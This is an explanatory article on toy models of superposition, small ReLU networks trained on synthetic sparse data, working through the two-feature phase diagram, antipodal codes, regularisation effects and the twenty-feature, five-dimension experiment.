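# Toy models of superposition: small ReLU networks trained on synthetic sparse data

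## What the toy networks are and why researchers build them

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on artificial data to find out when a network stores more pieces of information than it has dimensions. Each input is a list of numbers, most of them usually zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter one and then rebuilds the original as well as it can. Researchers generate the data themselves, so they know exactly what information it contains, and the network is small enough for them to read every weight after training. The best-known examples come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, and much of the later work varies their set-up.

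The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute. It grew out of a recurring problem in that field.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

For every input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. If every neuron represented one recognisable thing, a researcher could go through the network and list what each neuron represents. This works for some neurons, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else.

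A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic. In ResNet50, an image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that fires for lipstick and wild boars, and another that fires for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both as typical cases. Polysemantic neurons seem to be more common in language models, and Elhage and colleagues report that monosemantic ones are rare in large language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that fires for pieces of text in several well-separated clusters of meaning.

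Some of the measured polysemanticity is probably an artefact of language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested words with several senses and found that about 57% of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word form. Shared word forms don't explain the remaining pairs, or the example of the lipstick and the boars.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list three possible explanations: the network may store each property across a mixture of neurons for no particular reason, noise during training may spread one property over several neurons, or there may be too few neurons to give each property its own. Choosing between them would be easier with a list of the properties the network really represents, because researchers could check how it stores each one. Nobody has such a list for a large network. Any list researchers have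 was inferred from the same activations they are trying to explain, using a method with its own assumptions. Researchers therefore build toy networks, for which they have the list before training begins.

### Features as directions

A feature is one property of the input with its own value, such as how strongly a patch of an image resembles a floppy ear. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but that would exclude anything a protein-folding model may have found that chemists have not. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Toy networks avoid the problem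 because each feature is one coordinate of the synthetic input.

The activations of a layer with m neurons can be pictured as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in this space, and that the network represents several features at once by adding their directions up, each scaled by its value:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The familiar evidence that networks store features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The way networks are built also supports the idea, because a neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. The linearity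 claim covers only the step from feature values to activations, and a feature may still be a very complicated function of the raw input.

That leaves open which directions a network uses and whether they include the neuron axes. In a word embedding, there is no reason they should. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, the coordinates change but the network behaves exactly as before. This doesn't work for a layer that applies an activation function to each neuron separately. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its neuron axes are special. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but many still don't.

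Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has no more features than neurons. If two neurons each represent one feature, with values x₁ and x₂, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes the first neuron's activation (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second's (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both values perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse. Polysemanticity depends on where the neuron axes lie relative to the feature directions, whereas superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition on its own.

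### How there could be room for more

The superposition hypothesis makes the "too few neurons" explanation precise. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore store more than m features by using nearly perpendicular directions.

The price is interference. Suppose a readout estimates feature i by projecting the hidden vector h onto that feature's own direction. It gets

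Wᵢ·h = ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the second is a false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

Whether the error from sharing dimensions is worth accepting depends on how often features are active together and how much of the error the readout can remove. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with value 0.8, the three projections are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. A linear readout can't remove the two false values. A readout that ends in a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, returns the correct values of 0.8, 0 and 0. So three features fit into two dimensions without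 error, as long as no two are active at once.

When two of the three features are active, each one's reading drops by half of the other's value. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Sparsity makes these collisions rare. If each feature is independently active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active features have two or more. If each is active 5% of the time, the figure is about 5%.

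The ReLU alone does not remove interference between directions with a small positive overlap. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature at full strength adds 0.1 to its neighbour's reading, and the ReLU lets that through. Subtracting 0.1 before the ReLU removes this interference, but the neighbour's reading is then 0.1 too low whenever the neighbour is active. This is often a good trade when features are sparse.

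Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" simply for having more features than dimensions. One version of their paper also offers a formal test, that the matrix WᵀW cannot be inverted. Applied to every feature in the data this is too generous. Any network with fewer dimensions than inputs passes, including one that stores a few features perfectly and ignores the others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a tighter definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

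- every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps (has a non-zero dot product) with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
- a single decoder, meaning one fixed rule that turns the hidden vector into estimates, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

The measure of recovery is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The recovery condition requires a score of at least 1 − ε. It rules out sets of directions from which the values can't be recovered, while the overlap condition rules out the rotated pair of features. Because R² averages over inputs, the three features in a plane qualify if they are sparse enough, even though they occasionally collide.

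As Shi and colleagues point out, the definition does not require more features than dimensions. Two features at 80 degrees in a plane satisfy it. To capture the case that motivated this research, where features outnumber dimensions, they separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. Prieto and colleagues also distinguish superposition by the decoder it requires. They call it linear when a linear decoder is good enough, which can happen when features are correlated, and non-linear when it is not.

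### The basic experiment

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training alone would produce such an arrangement. Their input x has n coordinates, one for each feature. Each coordinate is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 2022 paper calls 1 − p the sparsity, S. In most experiments, all features share the same p. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input to h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i.

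They compare two networks that differ only in the last step:

- the linear model, x′ = WᵀWx + b
- the ReLU output model, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the bias b to make the following loss small, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The input vector represents an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and the experiment tests how much of that network's content a smaller one can carry. Three of the design choices are guesses about what real features are like. First, real features seem to be sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Second, there seem to be far more features than neurons. Language models can give facts about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments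 that such models read). Third, features differ in how much they help. In a classifier that has to tell breeds of dog apart, a floppy-ear detector reduces the error much more than many other detectors would. The importance weights represent this difference and lead the network to keep some features and drop others.

Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of values between 0 and 1 arbitrary, and mention exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural. Treating features as independent is also a large simplification, since some words in real text regularly appear together. Still, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this setup, with its squared-error loss, as the mainstream approach.

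The network compresses its input with a matrix W and reads it back with the transpose of W, so each feature has a single direction. With separate matrices, a feature would have one direction going in and another coming out. The transpose is also the correct inverse when the columns of W are exactly perpendicular and of unit length, so it should be roughly right when they are nearly so. But sharing the weights restricts the network. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout with its own weights can reach a lower error from the same hidden vectors, so the errors of a tied network are not the lowest that its geometry allows.

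For a feature that the network does not store, the bias can supply the best constant guess, which is the feature's average value, here p/2. For stored features, a negative bias removes small leaks in the way described above. The model includes a ReLU because, in a real network, a feature used in further computation eventually passes through an activation function. The ReLU also determines whether the model can store more than m features. The linear model keeps only the m most important features, each in its own dimension, however sparse the data. The ReLU output model does the same on dense data, but once features are sparse enough it stores extra ones along overlapping directions. The point where this change happens depends on both sparsity and importance, as can be seen in the smallest network, which has two features and one dimension.

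Two numbers for each of the features are enough to describe how a trained network represents them. The length ‖Wᵢ‖ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i fully and close to 0 if the network ignores it. The sum of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all other features j, where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, measures how much the other features overlap with feature i's direction. If the sum is 0, the feature has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the feature's readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

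Neither number refers to hidden neurons, because the hidden layer of this network has no activation function. Rotating all the columns of W together changes neither WᵀW nor any output, so the layer has no privileged basis. The basic toy network can therefore show superposition, but researchers can't use it to study polysemantic neurons, which prompted the research. To study those, Elhage and colleagues had to build further networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

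### Earlier versions of the idea, and replications

The idea that a network might spread concepts over many units goes back to 1986 work by Hinton and others, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The earliest use of "superposition" in roughly the present sense that Elhage and colleagues know of is in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016). A word such as "tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act, yet it gets a single vector. Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is close to a sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, weighted by how often each sense occurs.

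Arora and colleagues tested this with made-up ambiguous words. They took pairs of unrelated words, replaced both members of each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia, and compared the new token's vector with the predicted sum. For one standard embedding method, the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 with ten pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. They then recovered unlabelled senses using sparse coding, which represents each vector as a sum of only a few directions from a shared set. About 2,000 directions were enough for the whole vocabulary. This is good evidence that several meanings can share one vector. But they had no complete list of the true senses of real words, and the toy networks fill this gap.

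Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, explains why recovery might be possible. A vector cannot generally be reconstructed from fewer measurements than it has entries, but it often can be if most of its entries are zero. Compressed sensing does this by solving an optimisation problem for each vector, while the toy network uses a much weaker method, a single matrix and a ReLU. But the network learns its own measurements, and it may leave out some features to recover others better. Results from compressed sensing put limits on how many features such a network could hold.

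Neuroscientists have a related notion in population codes, where many neurons jointly represent a stimulus. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen stimuli, four shapes in four colours. One distributed code for them uses eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. Another uses four on-off neurons, with a different pattern for each stimulus. The second code has fewer neurons than there are shapes and colours, and Elhage and colleagues liken this kind of code to superposition. It saves neurons, but the patterns interfere if several stimuli appear at once. How often features occur together is central to the toy models, but Elhage and colleagues had not found it treated as central in the neuroscience they read.

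The basic 2022 results are easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues published the paper with invited comments from outside researchers with whom they had discussed early results. Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had replicated all the plots in the sections on basic results and the phase diagram, along with one on geometry. Tom McGrath at DeepMind reproduced the basic results and phase diagram sections and solved the smallest network exactly, apart from its bias. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI obtained similar plots "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, each replicated parts independently. Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger also replicated parts, working with Nicholas Schiefer, one of the original authors.

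Later papers have rebuilt the network for their own purposes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained one from scratch with 32 features, eight dimensions and p = 0.05. The network kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important. In an appendix to *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the same design stored 16 or 17 features in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in twenty. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error for a family of activation functions, and the bounds converge when the features are very sparse. These results make it unlikely that the 2022 findings came from a bug or a lucky run. They are not evidence about whether the features of a large network are sparse, independent or stored along directions, because all these replications adopted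 those assumptions along with the data.

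## Two features in one dimension

The smallest network that has to choose between features has two of them and one hidden dimension. Its weight matrix is just a pair of numbers, W = [w₁, w₂], so the whole network fits on three lines:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

x₁′ = ReLU(w₁h + b₁)

x₂′ = ReLU(w₂h + b₂)

*Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, an online notebook about this case, explains why a linear readout cannot recover both features from h in general. If both features vary freely between 0 and 1, the inputs fill a square. The network maps the square onto a line, and a linear readout can only put the outputs back on a line. According to the notebook, the network can get around this if the features are sparse, their values are never negative, and the output passes through a ReLU. Sparsity puts nearly all inputs at the origin or on one of the two axes. Because the values are never negative, the sign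 of h can indicate which axis an input lies on, and the ReLU lets each output respond to only one sign.

### On/off features

Shi and colleagues work through this case using the simplest possible data. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both features are equally important. They compare two codes, or choices of W.

The dedicated code, W = [1, 0], stores feature 1 perfectly and ignores feature 2. If the network always outputs 0 for feature 2, it makes a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is active, so its expected error is p.

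The antipodal code is W = [1, −1], which stores the features in opposite directions along the same line. With no bias, the four possible inputs give:

- (0, 0): h = 0, and the outputs are 0 and 0
- (1, 0): h = 1, and the outputs are 1 and 0
- (0, 1): h = −1, and the outputs are 0 and 1
- (1, 1): h = 0, and the outputs are 0 and 0

Only the last line has errors. That case occurs with probability p² and both features are wrong, so the antipodal code's expected error is 2p². This is less than the dedicated code's expected error of p whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.1 for the dedicated code and 0.02 for the antipodal code.

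That comparison puts the dedicated code at a slight disadvantage because it leaves out the bias. With b₂ = p, the network outputs the missing feature's mean instead of 0, and the error falls from p to the feature's variance, p(1 − p). The antipodal code without a bias then has the lower error only when p < 1/3.

But the antipodal code can use a bias too. Suppose both outputs get the same bias b, and the weights shrink so that w² = 1 − b. A feature that is active alone still reads (1 − b) + b = 1, and its partner's reading is still negative before the ReLU if b is below 1/2, so inputs with one active feature are still reconstructed exactly. At h = 0, both outputs are now b, a compromise between the correct values of 1 when both features are active and 0 when neither is. The best b is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), the probability that both features are active given h = 0. With that bias, the antipodal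 code beats the dedicated one at every p below 1/2, and the two tie at exactly 1/2. Adding a bias without shrinking the weights moves the boundary only from 0.33 to about 0.38.

| Code and readout | Expected error | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, other feature read as 0 | p | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dedicated, other feature read as its mean | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Antipodal, no bias | 2p² | 0.02 | 0.32 |
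| Antipodal, with bias and smaller weights | 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.0198 | 0.22 |

These refinements hardly matter for sparse features, where sharing is better by a factor of about five whichever readouts you compare, but they do matter near the boundary. At p = 0.4 the antipodal code wins only with a bias, so the claim that sharing is better below p = 1/2 is incomplete unless the readout is specified.

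### What a linear readout misses

The ReLU is essential to the antipodal solution. The best linear estimate of x₁ from the antipodal h is p + h/2. At p = 0.1, that gives 0.6 when feature 1 is active alone, −0.4 when feature 2 is active alone, and 0.1 otherwise. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, so its squared correlation with h is 1/2. As Shi and colleagues point out, a linear readout therefore explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. The ReLU readout without a bias explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

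This also shows why sharing the dimension doesn't help a linear network. Sharing leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, for a total loss of p(1 − p). The dedicated code has the same loss when it outputs the mean for the missing feature. If one feature matters more than the other, splitting the error between them is worse than putting all of it on the less important feature.

Researchers often test whether a network represents a property by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to its activations. Shi and colleagues use this example to warn that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. A probe on this hidden layer would score 0.5 for both features, although a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly when they are sparse.

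A code can have the lower error without storing both features well. Under the definition of superposition with a tolerance ε, the ReLU readout meets the tolerance when p is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.09 for ε = 0.1. Between that value and p = 1/3, the plain antipodal code has lower error than the dedicated one but does not meet the tolerance.

The limit comes from the network's decoder, not from h being a single number. The code W = [1, 2] gives h a different value for each of the four inputs (0, 1, 2 and 3), so an unrestricted decoder could recover both on/off features without error at any p. The network can't use this code because each output has only one ReLU, and a single ReLU can't turn 0, 1, 2, 3 into the 0, 1, 0, 1 that feature 1 requires.

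### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on features with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1 and varied the importance I of feature 2, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10. They varied p for both features together, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination of I and p, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then plotted whether the network dropped the extra feature, stored it in superposition with feature 1, or gave it the only dimension and dropped feature 1.

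*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the result a phase diagram, after the charts in physics that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure. The boundaries between the three outcomes depend on both sparsity and importance.

To explain the boundaries, Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of three candidates, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and compared them at each point. The calculation is short if you leave out the bias. A uniform value has a mean square of 1/3, so dropping the extra feature gives a loss of Ip/3 and dropping feature 1 gives a loss of p/3. The antipodal code, [1, −1], errs only when both features are active. It then outputs their difference for the larger one and 0 for the smaller one, so both outputs are too low by the smaller value. The smaller of two uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

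Sharing therefore beats dropping the extra feature when p < 2I/(1 + I), and beats dropping feature 1 when p < 2/(1 + I). If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is best only below p = 0.18. If one is twice as important, sharing is best below 0.67, and if they are equally important, it is best at every p below 1. In the same comparison, the boundary for on/off features was 1/2. Uniform values favour sharing because a collision usually leaves part of the larger value intact. If the dedicated code can output the mean, the boundary at equal importance falls to 4/7 (about 0.57), compared with 1/3 for on/off features.

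The boundaries are abrupt because the loss curves of different codes cross. When I = 0.5, dropping the extra feature gives a loss of p/6 and sharing gives p²/4, which are equal at p = 2/3. As p increases past that point, the best candidate switches from w₂ = −1 to w₂ = 0. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope drops from 1/3 to 1/6. Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition. Elhage and colleagues confirmed a crossing of this kind analytically for their candidates, and the trained networks appear to show the same sudden change. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, whereas in physics the term often refers to the limit of an infinitely large system.

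Comparing three candidates can't show whether a fourth choice of weights would do better, or whether the best weights jump from one candidate to another.

### McGrath's exact solution

Tom McGrath's exact solution, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, addresses both questions. It gives the expected loss for every pair of weights, again without a bias. The loss is hard to integrate because it contains a ReLU and the data is often exactly zero. McGrath represented the zeros as spikes of probability and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive. He could then plot the resulting formula as a surface over w₁ and w₂.

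Many of the minima on these surfaces resemble one of the three candidates, but their weights can take values other than 0, 1 and −1. In one of McGrath's examples, the minimum moves smoothly from one position to another as the sparsity changes, which he uses to explain why the phase diagram is blurry around the point where its three regions meet. So the transition is continuous along part of the boundary, and the sharp lines in the theoretical diagram are partly a result of comparing only three candidates.

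McGrath also found a regime that was not among the candidates. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are w₁ ≈ w₂ ≈ 1/√2, so the two features point the same way. He calls this the "confused feature" regime. The network stores the sum of the features and outputs half of it for each. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution without correlated features. The switch between the antipodal and the aligned weights appears to be abrupt.

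With equal importance, the aligned code has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. On fully dense data (p = 1) that is 1/12, against 1/3 for each of the three original candidates, and it stays below the loss of W = [1, −1] until p falls to 4/7. Much of this large advantage comes from leaving out the bias. Without a bias, a network can output positive values for both features only by giving them weights of the same sign. With a bias, the dedicated code can output the mean of the missing feature, which reduces its loss to the variance of that feature, also p/3 − p²/4, so the two codes tie at equal importance.

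Some of McGrath's loss surfaces have two separate minima, and near a boundary, training may reach the better one from a much smaller range of starting weights than the worse one. A phase diagram made from trained networks therefore shows the codes that training reached, which may not be the best ones. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction when they review these diagrams.

### A penalty on large weights

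The original experiment had no penalty on the size of the weights, although many networks are trained with one. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, a personal blog post, repeats the experiment with an added penalty of λ times the squared length of W, for λ between 0 and 0.1. As λ grows, the region where the two features share the dimension shrinks, because W = [1, −1] has a squared length of 2 and so has twice the penalty of W = [1, 0]. A fourth region also appears, in which the network stores neither feature. The post's trained networks roughly match its calculation for four candidate codes.

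The new region lies at the sparse end of the diagram, where sharing worked best before the penalty was added. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, but the penalty is fixed. With equal importance and a penalty of 0.01, storing nothing has the lowest total loss of the four options below about p = 0.03. Very rare features are then not stored at all, even though they would hardly ever interfere with each other.

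### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made a second phase diagram for three features in two dimensions. The first two features have importance 1, and the third is now the extra feature whose importance varies. They compared four codes:

- drop the extra feature and give each of the others a dimension
- drop one of the others
- store the extra feature and one of the others as an antipodal pair
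- store the other two as an antipodal pair and give the extra feature its own dimension

With two hidden dimensions, a very important feature can have one to itself while the less important features share the other. With only one, the network had to drop the other feature to do this. *toy models of superposition simplified by hand*, a LessWrong post, constructs the two-dimensional arrangement explicitly: the most important feature gets one axis, and the other two lie at +1 and −1 on the second. Without a bias, the same formulas as before give a loss of p²/3 for pairing the two original features and (1 + I)p²/6 for pairing the extra feature with one of them. The extra feature should be in the pair when its importance I is below 1 and have its own dimension when I is above 1. Elhage and colleagues again saw sudden changes between strategies, both in the calculation and in trained networks.

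They left out one obvious candidate, the code from the earlier example that spreads three directions evenly at 120 degrees. With on/off features and no bias, it makes no error when one feature is active. When two are active, each reads 1/2 instead of 1, an error of 1/2 in total. When all three are active, every output is 0 and the error is 3. The expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

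An antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of 2p². At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0165 for the even spread, 0.02 for the pair, and 0.1 for dropping a feature. Of these three options, the even spread has the lowest loss when p is below 1/3, the pair when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and dropping a feature when p is above 1/2.

The order is different for the uniform values that the 2022 experiment used. With equal importance and unit-length directions, the even spread has a loss of (3p² + p³)/8, which is more than the pair's p²/3 at every p. Leaving out the 120-degree code therefore probably did little harm to the theoretical diagram. But changing only the distribution of a feature's values, with the same sparsity and importance, changes the best arrangement.

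### Other activation functions

The antipodal code relies on the ReLU setting negative numbers to zero, so the phase diagram would probably look different with another activation function. If the activation function squared its input and there were no bias, a value of −1 would become 1, and each feature would fully activate its partner's output. GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU that many language models use, turns −1 into about −0.16, so it removes most but not all of the interference.

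In a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function", and that some functions seem to produce more polysemanticity than others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues published the full comparison in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). They trained networks with ReLU, GeLU and quadratic activations, using six features in three or five dimensions, and varied the importance of one feature relative to the rest. For each network they measured that feature's capacity, their name for feature dimensionality. Capacity is also the basis of a broader theory in the paper of how networks divide up their dimensions.

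They did this for the 2022 network and for one of their own, which computes a function of each feature, such as its square, and adds the results into a single number rather than rebuilding the input. The second network's diagram had the same general shape with all three activation functions. As the feature's importance grew, its capacity jumped from zero to a full dimension at mild sparsity, but rose gradually through a region of superposition at higher sparsity.

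In the 2022 network, by contrast, the feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, the value for one member of an antipodal pair, over a large part of the diagram. The region of superposition was also wider than in the other network. The feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other with six features in three dimensions, but not with six features in five dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the differences between the networks to "the nonlinearity and/or model", which is more cautious than Sachan's comment. The task evidently matters as well as the activation function, and the number of features per dimension changes the diagram even when both are fixed.

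## Twenty features of unequal importance in five dimensions

The phase diagrams show what happens to one extra feature while everything else stays fixed. To see what happens when there are many more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU output model with n = 20 features and m = 5 hidden dimensions. Feature i has importance Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature is 70% as important as the one before it. The first five carry 83% of the total importance, and the last is about a thousandth as important as the first. All twenty have the same activation probability p.

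*Toy Models of Superposition* compares several of these networks, trained at different values of p, with a linear model. An interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets visitors repeat the experiment with seven values of p between 1 and 0.001. At p = 1, all twenty features are active on every input. At p = 0.1, two are active on average, and at p = 0.001, only about one input in fifty has any active feature.

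### Reading a trained network

The simplest way to see what a network has stored is to look at the matrix WᵀW, which has one row and one column for each feature. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. If feature i is active alone with a value of 1, row i gives the twenty outputs before the network adds the bias and applies the ReLU. The diagonal entry, ‖Wᵢ‖², is the feature's own signal, and the other nineteen entries are interference.

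Suppose a network gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. WᵀW then has five 1s at the top of its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The bias is zero for those five features and p/2 for the other fifteen. An antipodal pair would appear in WᵀW as two 1s on the diagonal and a −1 in each of the two places where one feature's row crosses the other's column.

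A matrix with 400 entries is hard to read, so Elhage and colleagues also draw one bar per feature. The bar's length is ‖Wᵢ‖, and its colour shows the feature's overlap with the others, Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)². Both numbers are 1 for a feature in an antipodal pair.

### What the networks stored

As expected, the linear model stored only the five most important features, and the ReLU output model did the same on dense data. As p fell, the ReLU output model began to store more features along overlapping directions. Less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones began to do so only gradually. At first, the features shared dimensions in antipodal pairs. On the sparsest data, no feature had a dimension to itself, other arrangements had replaced the pairs, and the networks had some positive interference and negative biases.

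A network with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ gave essentially the same results at a larger scale. It has four features per dimension, like the smaller network, and its twenty most important features account for 88% of the total importance, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of size.

A smaller network with five features of varying importance in two dimensions follows the same sequence. On dense data it stores the two most important features. At p = 0.2 it stores the top four as two antipodal pairs and drops the fifth. At p = 0.1 it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon.

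### Why the linear model stops at five

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapt a formula from work by Saxe and others on how linear networks learn:

L ∝ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network doesn't fully store. Elhage and colleagues call it the feature benefit term, since storing a feature reduces it. The second sum is the loss from interference.

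They give the formula for Gaussian inputs, but it also holds for the sparse toy data if the bias is optimal. The squared error of a linear model depends only on the means, variances and correlations of the inputs. The toy features are uncorrelated and the bias corrects for their means, so the loss depends only on their variance, which is the same for every feature. Changing p changes this variance, which only rescales the loss, so the best weights are the same at every p.

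A network that stores the first five features perpendicularly can't reduce its loss by also storing the sixth. Storing the sixth at full length would remove a loss of I₆. But the first five directions already span the space, so the sixth one's squared overlaps with them add up to 1. These overlaps disturb the sixth feature's reading, which adds I₆ to the loss and cancels the benefit. They also disturb the other five readings, which adds at least I₅. A shorter direction for the sixth feature would add less loss, but never less than it removes.

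### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

The ReLU changes this balance because it treats positive and negative interference differently. To show how, Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

Here L₁ is the loss on inputs with one active feature, summed over all n choices of that feature. L₂ is the corresponding sum over all pairs of active features, and so on. L₀ is the loss on an input with no active features, where the correct output is zero and the network outputs ReLU(b). L₀ is zero as long as no bias is positive.

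Each additional active feature adds another factor of p, so L₁ matters most when p is small. With twenty features, 31% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one at p = 0.1. The share rises to 74% at p = 0.03, 91% at p = 0.01 and 99% at p = 0.001.

If the active feature has a value of 1, the one-active loss is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The full expression averages the same two kinds of error over values from 0 to 1. The two sums again describe benefit and interference. In the linear model, two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones, because the formula squares the dot product. In L₁, a negative dot product adds nothing to the loss if the bias is zero or negative, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero.

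Negative interference causes errors when both features are active, because it lowers readings that should be positive. How often this happens depends on which features overlap. If a network stores ten features as five antipodal pairs, two randomly chosen stored features are partners in only one case out of nine, and in the other eight the network can reconstruct both exactly. Elhage and colleagues note that errors compound less often when each feature overlaps with only a few others. L₁ then matters even more than it appears from the percentages above.

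### Which features share first

The same reasoning explains why sharing starts with the less important features. Suppose the network can use only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs, and the bias supplies the average value of any feature it drops. To store feature 6, the network has to put one of the first five into a pair, where collisions will sometimes make its output wrong. Choosing feature 5 adds the least to the loss, because it is the least important of the five. To store feature 7 as well, feature 4 also has to share, and so on.

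The losses are the same as for two features in one dimension. Before weighting by importance, a dropped feature costs p/3 − p²/4 and each member of a pair costs p²/6. Each step lowers the total loss once p is below the value shown:

| Next feature to store | Feature that loses its own dimension | Lowers the loss below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | p ≈ 0.51 |
| 7 | 4 | p ≈ 0.37 |
| 8 | 3 | p ≈ 0.24 |
| 9 | 2 | p ≈ 0.14 |
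| 10 | 1 | p ≈ 0.07 |

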